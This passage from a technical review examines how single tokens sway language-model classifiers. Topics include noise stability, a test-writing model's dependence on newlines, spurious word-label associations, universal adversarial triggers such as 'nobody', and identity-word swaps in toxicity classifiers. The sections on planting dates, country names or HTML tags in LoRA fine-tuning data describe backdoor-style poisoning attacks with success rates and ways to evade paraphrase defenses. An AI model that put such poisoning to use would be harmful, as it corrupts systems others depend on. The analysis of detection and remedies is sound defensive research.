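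In all three models, only 5 to 10 of the 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, but every token had some influence. The result for the first token partly matches earlier work on "attention sinks", tokens at the start of a text that attract a lot of attention.

Haris and colleagues compare the 5 to 10 tokens with a limit of 1,024 that they derive from Friedgut's theorem, presumably $2^{10}$ with the unknown constant set to 1. They conclude that the theorem is too loose to explain the concentration, and that average sensitivity is therefore an inadequate measure of simplicity. But a limit of 1,024 is uninformative when there are only 256 tokens. The theorem also limits the size of an approximating junta, not the number of tokens above a threshold. That number has a much tighter limit by simple arithmetic,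 since at most ten tokens can each have at least a tenth of the total in any model.

The lower end of the range is better evidence of imbalance. If five tokens each have at least a tenth of the influence, their combined share is at least 50%, compared with 2% if all 256 tokens had equal influence. Because these are shares of the gradient rather than of flips, they show that the models respond unevenly to small changes in the token vectors, but not that replacing one of the top five tokens would usually change the output.

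They are still right, more broadly, that average sensitivity doesn't determine how many inputs a function depends on. The parity of 13 bits has an average sensitivity of 13, and the majority of 255 bits has an average sensitivity of 12.7. The parity function depends on only 13 bits however long the text is, while any function that agrees with the majority on 90% of inputs must use a substantial fraction of the 255 bits.

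### Noise stability

Haris and colleagues propose noise stability as a better measure. It changes many inputs at once, where a flip rate changes one. Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, describes it as an election in which each vote has a small chance of being misrecorded. Start with random bits $x$ and make a noisy copy $y$ by keeping each bit with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and reversing it otherwise. The noise stability is the average product of the two outputs,

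$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho[f] = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x)f(y)].$$

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that when each output is +1 or −1, this equals twice the probability that the output stays the same, minus one.

The majority of three bits can serve as an example. As a polynomial, it is $\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 c - \tfrac12 abc$. The average product of a bit and its noisy copy is $\rho$, so a term with one bit keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its squared coefficient and a term with three bits keeps $\rho^3$. The stability is therefore

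$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho = \tfrac34\rho + \tfrac14\rho^3.$$

If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the stability is 0.6 + 0.128 = 0.728, so the output flips 13.6% of the time. The table compares this with other functions at the same noise level.

| Function | Inputs it depends on | Average sensitivity | Noise stability | Outputs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(3a+b+c) | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 10.0% |
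| Majority of 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 13.6% |
| Parity of 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.51 | 24.4% |
| Parity of 13 | 13 | 13 | 0.05 | 47.3% |
| Majority of 255 | 255 | 12.7 | 0.59 | 20% |

When the noise is very weak, it rarely reverses more than one bit, so the probability that the output flips is approximately the chance of reversing a given bit times the average sensitivity. Noise stability adds information beyond average sensitivity only at higher noise levels, where the effects of several reversals can combine or cancel out.

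Noise stability depends on how many inputs act together, not on how many inputs matter in total. In the last two rows, the majority of 255 bits is far more stable than the parity of 13, though it depends on about twenty times as many inputs. Parity multiplies all 13 bits in one term, whereas most of the majority function's behaviour comes from terms with few bits.

Noise stability gives tighter upper limits than average sensitivity on the weight of the higher-order terms, meaning the sum of their squared coefficients. If all the squared coefficients add up to 1, the weight of terms with at least $T$ inputs is at most $I/T$, where $I$ is the average sensitivity, and at most $(1-\mathrm{Stab}_\rho)/(1-\rho^T)$, where $\mathrm{Stab}_\rho$ is the noise stability. For the majority function on 255 inputs, with $T = 15$ and $\rho = 0.8$, these limits are 85% and 42%. Haris and colleagues computed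 both limits for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, and those from noise stability were two to ten times lower. This is evidence that the models' outputs depend little on interactions among many tokens, though the outputs could still depend on many tokens individually.

### Training for stability

Haris and colleagues also trained small transformers to be stable. For each training text, they made a noisy copy by replacing some tokens at random, ran the model on both, and rewarded it for giving the same answer a high probability in both cases. If $M(X)_i$ and $M(Y)_i$ are the probabilities of answer $i$ for the original and the copy, the training loss becomes

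$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = \ell - \gamma \sum_i M(X)_i\,M(Y)_i,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reward. This requires one extra run of the network per training step.

The method sped up learning on three tasks. On addition modulo 113, the model suddenly began to generalise after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500, a 36% speed-up. Learning the parity of two or three bits, with some wrong training labels, was about 35% faster. On next-word prediction, the model reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. That model was tiny, with a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples, so this speed-up may not carry over to models of practical size.

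It is unclear why the reward speeds up learning. The parity functions in the experiment are less stable than an untrained transformer, and an ordinary model became less stable during training before its accuracy on new data improved, so the reward pushes the model away from the stability of the correct function. The reward may help because it also encourages confidence. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each on both texts, the sum is 0.5, but if it is certain of the same answer both times, the sum is 1. A comparison with a reward for confidence alone could test this. Faster learning is also not evidence that the model came to depend on fewer tokens.

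### Line breaks in a model that writes software tests

Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, found an extreme imbalance in a model that helps write tests for Java programs. A test can check that a program returns the right value or that it raises an exception (an error signal) when something goes wrong. The model reads the start of a test, the code under test and its documentation, then decides which kind of check to write. It does not have to choose the type of exception.

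TOGLL, the main model in the study, has 110 million parameters. On tests from 25 Java projects, it correctly predicted an exception in 99.98% of the cases that called for one. This figure leaves out tests that called for an ordinary check, so a model that always predicted an exception would score 100%. Programmers often document exceptions in clauses marked "@throws". Deleting these clauses barely affected accuracy. Among inputs that had such a clause, the largest drop for any of three systems was 0.54 percentage points.

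For each of 19,805 correct exception predictions, Hossain and colleagues estimated every token's contribution by multiplying its vector at the model's sixth layer by its gradient. They ranked the tokens by the size of this estimate, leaving out the last five positions because tokens there tend to score highly whatever they are. They then replaced tokens with a neutral placeholder in ranked order, keeping earlier replacements in place, until the prediction flipped or they had made 30 replacements.

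Within 30 replacements, 96.89% of the predictions flipped, and the median number needed was 4. In 97.81% of the flips, the last token replaced was structural, such as a newline, tab or bracket. The newline token alone accounted for 81.86%, and words related to exceptions for 0.13%.

These are not single-token flip rates, because the replacements accumulate. A median of 4 means that fewer than half of the predictions that flipped had done so after three replacements, so replacing only the top-ranked token must have flipped fewer than half of them. A better ranking might have found a smaller set of tokens that was enough, so 4 is an upper estimate of how many replacements it takes to flip a typical one of these predictions.

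The method also credits each flip to the last token replaced, even if earlier replacements had larger effects. Suppose a prediction has a margin of 5 points and four replacements lower it by 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6. The fourth has the smallest effect but gets all the credit because it brings the total past 5. The 81.86% is therefore the share of flips that a newline completed, not the newline's share of total influence. If newlines filled most of the top ranks, they would also complete most of the flips.

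The results also depend on which layer's vectors are used to rank the tokens. By the sixth layer, attention has mixed information from other tokens into the vector at each newline, so a newline can rank highly because its vector carries information about the surrounding code. When the researchers ranked tokens by their input vectors instead, newlines completed 42.56% of the flips and the median rose to 11. Structural tokens still completed 83.26%, so their importance does not depend entirely on the layer.

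A program had generated the original tests, so Hossain and colleagues repeated the experiment on tests written by developers. They also repeated it on a larger model, Doc2OracLL, which has 7 billion parameters. They allowed up to 500 replacements for this model because 30 flipped almost none of its predictions.

| Model and tests | Predictions flipped | Median replacements | Share of eligible tokens replaced (median) | Flips completed by the top token | Flips completed by the top three |
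|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGLL, generated | 96.89% | 4 | 2.44% | 81.86% | 92.62% |
| TOGLL, developer-written | 98.77% | 3 | 1.84% | 81.38% | 91.64% |
| Doc2OracLL, generated | 92.89% | 198 | 90.13% | 4.00% | 11.37% |
| Doc2OracLL, developer-written | 90.64% | 199 | 92.13% | 4.30% | 10.97% |

The imbalance therefore isn't an inevitable result of the task or of machine-generated tests. It is also far greater than in BERT's vocabulary, where the most powerful words accounted for at most about 1% of possible flips, although that experiment inserted words instead of removing them.

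The figures for Doc2OracLL are harder to interpret. Its decisions may depend on many tokens, as Hossain and colleagues conclude, or the ranking may have missed the important ones. The model may also predict an exception by default when the input makes little sense. The experiment counted only flips away from "exception", so a model with that default would seem very stable. TOGLL may have the opposite default and switch to an ordinary check whenever placeholders disrupt the layout. Replacing the same number of random tokens, and repeating the experiment on tests that call for an ordinary check, would help distinguish these explanations.

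Hossain and colleagues argue that TOGLL has learned patterns in how its examples are formatted. A more natural test would reformat the code without changing what it does. If predictions then flipped, the model's dependence on layout would be a practical problem, not just a reaction to placeholders.

### Models that sample their answers

Both models gave identical accuracies in three repeated runs, so the researchers could attribute a flip to the replaced tokens. Many chatbots choose their words at random according to the model's probabilities, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. If a model labels a review "positive" 70% of the time and "negative" 30% of the time, two answers to the unaltered review disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If changing a word lowers the chance of "positive" to 60%, comparing one answer to the original with one answer to the altered review would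 give a flip rate of 46%, nearly all of it due to chance.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* solves this problem by comparing whole distributions of answers. For each token in a prompt, the method works as follows:

1. It finds several replacement tokens with the most similar vectors.
2. It collects many answers to the original prompt and to each altered prompt.
3. It converts every answer into a vector that represents its meaning, so that two wordings of the same advice count as similar.
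4. It measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, and averages the results over the replacements and over every place where the token occurs.

The default measure is the energy distance. Let $A$ be the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the altered one, and let $B$ and $C$ be the average distances between answers within each set. The energy distance is

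$$E = 2A - B - C.$$

In the review example, if the distance is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, $A$ is 0.46, $B$ is 0.42 and $C$ is 0.48, so $E$ is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. If altering the word had no effect, $E$ would be 0. If it lowered the chance of "positive" from 70% to 10%, $E$ would be 0.72.

With a limited number of answers, the distance is rarely exactly zero even when a token has no effect, so the method also computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the token had no effect. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* takes this as confirmation that the model is stable, but too few answers could produce the same result. In the review example, about 170 answers to each prompt are needed before a difference of 10 percentage points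 exceeds the usual 95% margin of error. Testing one replacement for each word of a 100-word review would therefore take about 17,000 answers.

Averaging p-values over the replacements can also hide a real effect. If one replacement has a p-value of 0.001 and four others have p-values of 0.5, the average is 0.4, which suggests no effect. Testing many tokens can produce false positives. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about five of 100 tokens with no effect would seem significant by chance if each had a single valid p-value.

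Seven language models gave very different rankings of the words in the medical prompt. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest between any two models was 0.44. The models may depend on different words, but random variation in the answers would also lower the correlations. Ranking the words twice with the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

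## Tokens that training data ties to a label

An imbalance like TOGLL's can come from the training data. If a token appears more often with one label than with the others, a classifier can lower its training loss by treating the token as evidence for that label. Researchers call the token spurious if it doesn't affect the correct answer.

### Why training favours such tokens

The usual training loss for a text is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If two labels are equally common, a classifier that ignores the text can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693. If a date appears in half of the positive film reviews and in none of the negative ones, the classifier can label the reviews with a date (a quarter of the total) at almost no loss. One third of the remaining reviews are positive, so the best constant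 prediction has an average loss of 0.637 on them. The overall loss is 0.75 × 0.637 = 0.477, a fall of nearly a third, although the classifier has learned nothing about opinions of films. If every positive review had a date, the loss could fall to zero.

Training data also contains little evidence against such a rule. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) points out that a random sample of texts almost never includes two that differ in a single word, so the sample rarely shows whether that word matters.

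### A test for single words

Gardner and colleagues make the strict assumption that no single word should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task. Formally, $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $i$, where $x_i$ is 1 if a text contains word $i$ and $y$ is one of two labels. They call tasks that satisfy this assumption competency problems, and they treat every association between one word and a label as spurious.

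In a simple model of how biased data collection produces these associations, a person draws texts from an unbiased source but rejects a negative text containing word $i$ with probability $r_i$ and draws again. Among the collected texts with that word, the share of positive ones is $1/(2-r_i)$. If $r_i = 1/3$, a person who draws 100 positive and 100 negative texts containing the word keeps all the positive ones and about 67 negative ones, so 60% are positive. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the share at 60% and only makes the bias easier to detect.

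The test compares the observed share $\hat p$ with the share $p_0$ expected if there is no association. For a word that occurs $n$ times,

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

For a word that appears 400 times, 60% of them with one of two balanced labels, the numerator is 0.10 and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.25/400} = 0.025$, so $z = 4$. If the word had no association with the label, a value this high would occur about once in 30,000 tries.

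That is strong evidence for a word chosen in advance, but checking a whole vocabulary takes tens of thousands of tests. For a dataset with 28,000 different words, Gardner and colleagues divided their 1% significance level by 28,000, which raises the required $z$ to about 5. The example word would then need about 620 occurrences to count as an artefact.

A weak association can also have a high $z$ if the word is common. A word that appears with one label 51% of the time has a $z$ of 6 if it occurs 90,000 times. Gardner and colleagues counted repeated uses within a text as separate occurrences, which can exaggerate the evidence because those uses share a label.

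The word "amazing" is a problem for the assumption because it does suggest that a review is favourable. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) makes the more usual distinction between genuine tokens, such as "good" and "boring", and spurious ones, such as "Nolan". Gardner and colleagues agree that "amazing" helps a classifier label reviews, but they argue that a competent reader would not rely on the word alone, since it can also appear in negations and sarcasm. A test of understanding therefore has to remove the association between the word and the label, even if a practical review classifier should use it.

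The reply works for "amazing", but the assumption is too strict for some tasks. In one of the datasets that Gardner and colleagues tested, the task is to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". They concede that the combination of "have" and "of" almost determines the answer but is not an artefact, because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in modern English. The $z$-statistic can find an association, but a person has to decide whether a classifier should use it.

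### Negations in language inference

The dataset with 28,000 words was SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise followed by a hypothesis. A classifier predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and a quick way to contradict a premise about a man playing a guitar is to write that nobody is playing one.

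With three equally common labels, $p_0$ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues found very many words above the threshold. "Nobody" appeared almost only with contradiction, but many common words had smaller, still statistically significant associations. "For" and "to" had the highest $z$ for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

To test whether models learned these associations, they gave a fine-tuned ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) inputs of only one word. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability on the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The gap for entailment was only 2.2 points in a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data. These are differences in probability on very unnatural inputs,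 so they don't measure how often the words flip the prediction for a full sentence pair.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) had already found evidence in full pairs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, they searched for single words that would mislead SNLI classifiers when added to the front of every hypothesis. They averaged HotFlip's gradient estimate over many texts to find one word that worked on all of them. The three classifiers, ESIM and two versions of DA, were older networks, not transformers. The search used gradients from only ESIM and one version of DA. The table gives the accuracy of all three with no added word and with one of the most damaging words for each label.

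| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front. At least 99.8% of the entailment pairs it had previously labelled correctly must have flipped.

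Some of these flips are defensible, since a reader might take "nobody" as a clumsy negation of the sentence. Wallace and colleagues also tried words chosen only for their strong association with contradiction in the training data. Adding "tv" lowered DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%, slightly below the 2.26% for "no". Since "tv" does not negate anything, the training data explains the drop much better than the word's meaning does.

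Contradictions were harder to flip. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers treated words shared by the premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. Adding the same word each time cannot reliably increase that overlap, because each premise is different. A word can therefore have a flip rate near 100% on texts with one label and a low rate on texts with another.

### Planting tokens in fine-tuning data

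In natural data, the effect of a word's association with a label is hard to separate from the effect of its meaning. *LoRA Users Beware* (2025) avoids this problem by planting dates, country names or HTML tags in the training texts of one label and then fine-tuning language models. Mateos Salles (2026) describes the same experiments in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*. The main models were two from Snowflake's Arctic family (22 and 335 million parameters), two from Apple's OpenELM family (270 million and 3 billion) and Meta's LLaMA-3 (8 billion).

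The four datasets were film reviews (IMDB, two labels), financial statements (three), multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA, five) and short biographies labelled by occupation (Bias in Bios, 28). The researchers added tokens to between 0% and 100% of one label's texts, and the amount added to each text ranged from a single token to 10% of the text's length. They counted a date such as "2014-09-25" as one token, although most models split it into several.

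They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the correction is the product of a 1,000-by-$r$ matrix and an $r$-by-1,000 matrix, where $r$ is the rank. Instead of a million numbers, LoRA trains 2,000 at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64.

The clearest evidence that a single planted item can override the rest of a review comes from adding a date to all 25,000 test reviews, whatever their label. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews labelled 56% of them negative. That share rose to 98.7% for a classifier trained with a date in every negative review, while one trained with a date in every positive review labelled 98.0% of them positive.

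Most of the other results use a less direct measure: each classifier's accuracy on texts with planted tokens minus its accuracy on clean texts. The tokens were planted as in training, so that each appeared only with its own label. Both accounts call this gap "accuracy degradation", but it is a gain in accuracy when the token is present. The table shows the gap in percentage points for the larger Arctic model on film reviews, with tokens in half of one label's texts.

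| Planted tokens | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| One country | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Dates, 10% of text | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Countries, 10% of text | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of text | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |

Planting more tokens per text always increased the gap, especially at rank 1. Their position hardly mattered. At rank 1, with dates making up 10% of the text, the gap was 11.64 points when the dates were at the beginning, 11.54 at the end and 11.66 at random positions. With one planted token, the gap also grew as more of the label's training texts contained it, and rank had the largest effect when at least 50% of them did.

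Mateos Salles concludes that a higher rank makes a classifier more dependent on a single planted token but more robust when there are many. The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the gap. Suppose the token appears in a share $s$ of one label's test texts, there are $K$ labels, and the classifier gets a share $c$ of that label's clean texts right. If the token always produces its label, the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) is

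$$\text{gap} = \frac{s(1-c)}{K}.$$

With $s = 1/2$ and $K = 2$, a classifier that recognises 84% of clean positive reviews has a gap of 4 points, and one that recognises 96% has a gap of 1 point. The token completely controls both classifiers, and the gap is smaller for the second only because it made fewer mistakes that the token could correct.

This could explain much of the apparent robustness. When the tokens made up 10% of the text, LLaMA-3-8B had gaps of only 0.81 to 0.95 points on film reviews, but a classifier that is right 96% of the time would have about the same gap if the tokens completely controlled its predictions. On CommonSenseQA the largest possible gap is about 10 points, and several of the smaller models reached it. The smallest Arctic model at rank 1 had the highest gap on film reviews, 20.14 points, which implies that it recognised at most 19% of positive reviews without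 a date. It had apparently learned to treat a missing date as evidence of a negative review.

At rank 64 the same model's gap was 6.97 points, so it must have correctly classified many more clean positive reviews. That is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the model would still classify a negative review correctly if a date were added. Longer training also reduced the gap at rank 1, from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 5.27 after 30,000, but the same caution applies. Adding the token to texts with other labels and counting flips would show whether it still changes predictions.

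The finding for single tokens is more secure, because better accuracy on clean texts should shrink the gap. For country names the gap instead rose from 0.67 to 3.00 points, which probably reflects greater reliance on them. Dates are an exception, perhaps because even a rank-1 correction could detect their distinctive format.

Mateos Salles attributes the effect of rank to the number of directions in which LoRA can change a model. Learning a planted token takes only one direction, while learning what a review means takes several, so at rank 1 the two compete. This is a plausible reason for the poor clean accuracy at rank 1. Mateos Salles also claims that a single planted token explains the training labels well enough on its own, while heavy planting leaves more for the model to learn from meaning. But the token appeared in half of one label's texts in both conditions, so it left the same texts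 unexplained.

The gaps also appear without LoRA. When the researchers trained all the weights, the gaps on film reviews ranged from 1.46 points for the smaller OpenELM model to 14.79 points for the larger one.

### Finding the tokens after training

A flip test can find a planted token if it inserts that token into texts with other labels. One could add each of 30,000 vocabulary entries to the front of 100 held-out texts, which takes 3 million runs, and rank the entries by flip rate. One position may be enough, because placement made little difference in the planting experiments. Recording the new label also helps, since a token tied to one label should push most texts towards that label. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans a full vocabulary in a related way to find planted tokens in LoRA add-ons for image generators. It repeats tokens in the input and looks for an unusually concentrated response.

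A scan for flips would also rank "amazing" highly, so someone still has to judge whether each word's influence is legitimate. If the training data is available, the $z$-statistic can provide a shortlist of words to check. A date planted in 6,250 positive reviews and no negative ones has a $z$ of 79.

Both methods can miss a link between a label and a whole category of tokens, such as dates. In most of the planting experiments, each text received a different date, and the classifiers learned to respond to dates in general. If the dates come from a 200-year range, there are about 73,000 possibilities, so most of the dates used would appear only once. A word seen once with one of two balanced labels has a $z$ of at most 1. The test would detect the pattern only if someone counted all dates as one feature. A vocabulary scan has a similar problem if the vocabulary contains "2014" and "-" but no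 complete date.

Tests that delete or mask words are even less likely to help, because they only measure tokens already in the text. If the test reviews contain no dates, a classifier that relies on dates can have the same flip rate as one that ignores them. Accuracy on such reviews doesn't reveal the problem either. With one planted token, accuracy on clean film reviews stayed mostly flat as the rank increased, while accuracy on reviews with the token rose.

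Random replacement may insert the token by chance, but too rarely to change the average noticeably. Suppose a researcher tries ten random words at every position of 1,000 reviews with 200 words each. That makes 2 million replacements, so each token in a vocabulary of 30,000 would be inserted about 67 times. If the token flipped the prediction in half of those cases, it would add 0.0017 percentage points to the flip rate.

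Even when the token is present, a single-token test can miss its effect if the input contains other tokens like it. If 20 words of a review are dates, removing one leaves 19, and replacing one with a similar token may just insert another date.

Mateos Salles proposes looking at attention instead. In the reported cases, attention was more concentrated in texts with planted tokens, and its entropy (a measure of how evenly it is spread) was below 95% of the value for the other label. However, in the printed examples, the review with the planted date is also much shorter than the one without. Evenly spread attention has lower entropy over fewer words, even without a planted token, so the comparison should use the same review with and without the token.

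### Rebalancing and editing the data

The simplest remedy for a known spurious token is to delete it everywhere or add it equally often to texts with the other labels. The token then no longer predicts the label, so relying on it no longer lowers the training loss. Xu and colleagues' retraining method partly automates this, since some of its altered texts contain words that are more common with other labels.

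To remove natural associations between words and labels, researchers often edit existing texts and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues show that this works when the edits are independent of the words and change the label half the time. For example, 60% of the texts containing some word might be positive. If editors leave the word in place and their edits change the label with probability $s$, the positive share of the edited texts containing it is $0.6(1-s) + 0.4s$. At $s = 0.5$ this is 50%. At $s = 1$ it is 40%, so the word is now equally biased toward the negative label.

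Two sets of edits fit this pattern. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the median word had an edit sensitivity of 0.43, and almost all associations between words and labels in the edited questions fell within the range expected by chance. In the edited IMDB reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the associations were much the same as in the original reviews. Training on the original and edited reviews together could cancel the bias for words that editors leave unchanged, but it would not help with words like "amazing", which editors tend to remove when they make a review negative.

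Filtering can also reduce the associations. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer of them in the SNLI examples that an earlier method had classified as ambiguous, about 24% of the data once balanced, than in a random sample of the same size. Training on these ambiguous examples had also improved performance on new kinds of data in earlier work. But filtering discards whole examples because of one word, and it could remove nearly every example that contains a word like "nobody". Hiring more writers dilutes each writer's personal habits, but not the habits that most writers share.

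Rewriting the training texts is less reliable. The attack in *LoRA Users Beware* added the opposite label's token to clean test texts. Paraphrasing the training data with a language model cut the attack's success rate from 50.1% to 18.8%. The paraphrases tended to drop stray punctuation and HTML but keep names and numbers, which fit naturally into a sentence. In eight settings where more than 75% of the planted tokens survived, the attack succeeded between 62.4% and 85.2% of the time. Mateos Salles found that grammar-correction software offered no meaningful protection.

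## Swapping identity words in toxicity and sentiment classifiers

Words that name a group of people can act much like planted tokens. "Gay" occurs so often in abusive comments that a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as abuse. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that flags toxic comments, meaning those rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

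Researchers test a classifier's sensitivity to identity words by swapping one group's name for another's and counting how many predicted labels change. The new sentence is usually grammatical and should usually get the same label, so these flips are easier to interpret than those caused by substituting random words.

### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues used 50 identity terms, of which 47 were single words. They used 35 of the single words in training and held back the other 12. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that comment $x$ is toxic, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of copies of $x$ in which another identity term replaces the original one. A classifier has counterfactual token fairness if $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ never differ by more than a chosen limit for any copy $x'$. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the differences:

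$$\mathrm{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |p(x) - p(x')|.$$

The gap, like other measures of change in probability, does not determine the flip rate. For example, an average gap of 0.14 can occur with any flip rate from 0% to 100%.

The classifiers were convolutional networks, not transformers, and learned from Wikipedia comments. Garg and colleagues measured the gap on comments of at most ten tokens from another forum, and compared three remedies:

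- Hiding: a single placeholder replaces every identity word, so the classifier cannot tell which group a comment mentions.
- Augmentation: the training data also includes swapped copies of the comments, with their original labels.
- Logit pairing: the training loss includes a penalty, $\lambda\,|g(x) - g(x')|$, where $g$ is the network's raw score before its conversion to a probability, $x'$ is a randomly swapped copy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

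| Method | Non-toxic comments, training words | Non-toxic comments, held-out words | Toxic comments, training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Hiding | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

None of the remedies noticeably harmed overall performance, but they did little for words outside the training list. The strongest penalty cut the gap by 99% on the training words but by only about 16% on held-out words. Augmentation helped little even on the training words, and it raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226 on non-toxic sentences built from templates.

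A classifier with a gap of zero can also mislabel sentences. With identity words hidden, the classifier gave "Some people are" the same score, 0.61, whether the next word was "gay", "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim". At a cut-off of 0.5, swapping these words never flips the label, but the classifier wrongly labels all four sentences toxic. The original classifier got three of the four right. Logit pairing did better, with scores of 0.13 or 0.14 for all four.

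### CheckList's invariance tests

The CheckList toolkit made swap tests easy to run on any classifier. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used it to test three commercial sentiment services and BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the label, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. The model fails if its label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. The failure rate is therefore a flip rate that excludes label changes where the probability moves by 0.1 or less.

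| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap locations | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Swap people's names | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Swap neutral words | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

The last two rows are a useful baseline. Every model failed less often when a person's name changed than when a neutral word such as "the" changed. Only Google's and Amazon's models failed more often when a location changed than when a neutral word did. Most of these figures are therefore evidence of general instability rather than a particular sensitivity to names or places.

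Evidence of bias is much clearer in a simpler test with sentences such as "I am a black woman". The commercial services always labelled them neutral. BERT always predicted negative for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian" and positive for "Asian" and "straight", so swapping "gay" for "straight" in this template flipped its label every time. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that passing such an easy test doesn't show the commercial services were fair.

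### Identity swaps in large language models

Both studies predate the use of large language models as classifiers, but the test sentences in *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) allow a comparison across the two periods. *HateCheck* fills each of 421 templates with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. One BERT classifier was right on 34.9% of the sentences about women and 73.9% of those about gay people. The correct label is the same in both versions, so swapping one group for the other must have flipped the prediction for at least 39% of the templates.

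*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models from Chinese companies on the same templates in September 2026. Each model was asked for a label, a confidence score and a short reason, with the sampling temperature set to zero to limit random variation. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full HateCheck test. Changing the group named in the template changed the label at least once in 10.5% of the 325 hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

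Even the highest of these rates, which counts a flip between any two of the seven groups, is far below the older BERT classifier's lowest rate for a single swap, 39%. The comparison is approximate because the 39% figure covers all 421 templates. HateCheck has also been public for years, so the newer models may have seen its sentences in training and could flip more often on unfamiliar text.

Hate aimed at women is still what the models miss most often. On hateful templates that differed only in the group named, Hy4's miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the other six groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Wang and Song call the problem structural because it has persisted across such different models. That seems too strong, since MiniMax's miss rate for women was only 0.6 points higher, which could be chance, and Google's Perspective service was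 already about equally accurate for all seven groups in 2020.

The models' explanations suggest where the difference arises. In Hy4's explanations, "I really can't stand women like you" was personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people was hate speech. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates where it did not flag the version about women but flagged another. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its label, but a moderator who relied on them would apply different standards to different groups.

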